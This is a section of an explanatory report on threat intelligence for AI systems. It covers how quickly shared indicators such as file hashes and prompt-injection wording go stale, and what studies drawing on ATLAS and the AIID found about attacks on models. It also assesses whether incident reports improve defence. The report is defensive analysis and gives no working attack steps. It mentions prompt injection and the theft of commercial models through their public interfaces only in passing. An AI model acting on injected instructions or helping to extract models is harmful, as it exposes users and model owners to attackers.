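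| What defenders share | What makes it obsolete | Likely useful life for blocking new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file hash | Any change to the file | Hours or days once the attacker notices |
| Exact wording of a prompt injection | A reworded prompt or an updated model | Hours or days |
| Repository or account name | Removal, or a new account | Days |
| Network address | A new server, or a new tenant at the old address | Days to months |
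| Similarity code | A larger rewrite, or a different base model | Perhaps weeks or months |
| Log pattern | Different tools, or steps spread over several tasks | Months |
| Technique and conditions | A redesign of the product | Months or years |

An old hash can still show an investigator that a developer downloaded an attacker's previous file a year ago, even though it won't stop the next one.

### Searching the databases for patterns

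Researchers have also tried to learn from many records at once. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AIID and 55 from academic papers. They used a language model to extract attack methods and weaknesses from more than 300 articles, and examined 854 machine learning repositories.

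They found that attackers most often targeted testing, everyday use, training and data collection, which together cover nearly every stage of a model's development and use. The most frequent flaws in the repositories were denial of service, poor input checks and buffer overflows, all familiar from ordinary software. They also identified threats they could not find in ATLAS, such as theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces.

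About 59% of the threats in the sample came from academic papers, so the patterns partly reflect what researchers like to study. The paper reports that convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images, are among the most targeted models. It gives GPT-2 as an example, but GPT-2 is a transformer that generates text, so the finding is doubtful until somebody checks the labels.

The 89 attack scenarios that Krawczyk and colleagues attribute to ATLAS and the AIID come from a 2022 study by two of the same researchers. But ATLAS had only 15 case studies in October 2021, and the later study took just 12 threats from the AIID. Many of the 89 scenarios therefore probably came from other sources, perhaps academic papers.

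Krawczyk and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. But in September 2025 ATLAS had only 33 case studies and 112 techniques and sub-techniques, so the 500 records can't be ATLAS case studies. The percentages are not usable evidence about real attacks until someone identifies where the records came from.

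A developer's own records allow a more direct analysis of attacks carried out with AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to classify a year of misuse that Anthropic had investigated. They concluded that the results challenge the assumption that attackers' technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, indicates how dangerous they are. This makes sense if a model can supply techniques that its user does not understand. It is also a reason not to rank incidents by the number of techniques in their ATLAS or ATT&CK mappings.

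### Whether this improves the defence of AI systems

There appears to be no published study showing that intelligence from incidents makes AI systems safer. Krawczyk and colleagues expect a shared knowledge base to help tools scan models before use and compare suspicious behaviour with past cases, but they don't test this themselves. Cunningham and Dotter report how much MITRE has added to ATLAS but don't report how many attacks its users have stopped.

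The Hugging Face case is the best evidence among the examples here, because a report led directly to a better scanner. The improvement is easy to check with the one-byte test. Nobody has published how many malicious files the new version has since caught, or how soon Hugging Face would have found the flaw without the report.

Experience in conventional security suggests that a map of techniques that looks complete is a poor substitute for such evidence. Sundar's research centre at MITRE examined 144 detection rules for Windows logs and concluded that mapping rules to ATT&CK does not by itself show how well they work. A rule may detect one way of carrying out a technique and miss many others. Similarly, a company could block a single phrase used in indirect prompt injection and then mark the whole technique as covered in ATLAS.

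Researchers could test the value of incident reports by building detection rules from all the incidents known by a certain date and running them against attacks from the following year. For comparison, a second team would write rules from general knowledge of AI security without seeing the incidents. If the incident-based rules caught more attacks without raising many more false alarms, the reports would have proved useful. The test would require later attacks documented in enough technical detail to replay, and few public records have that detail.
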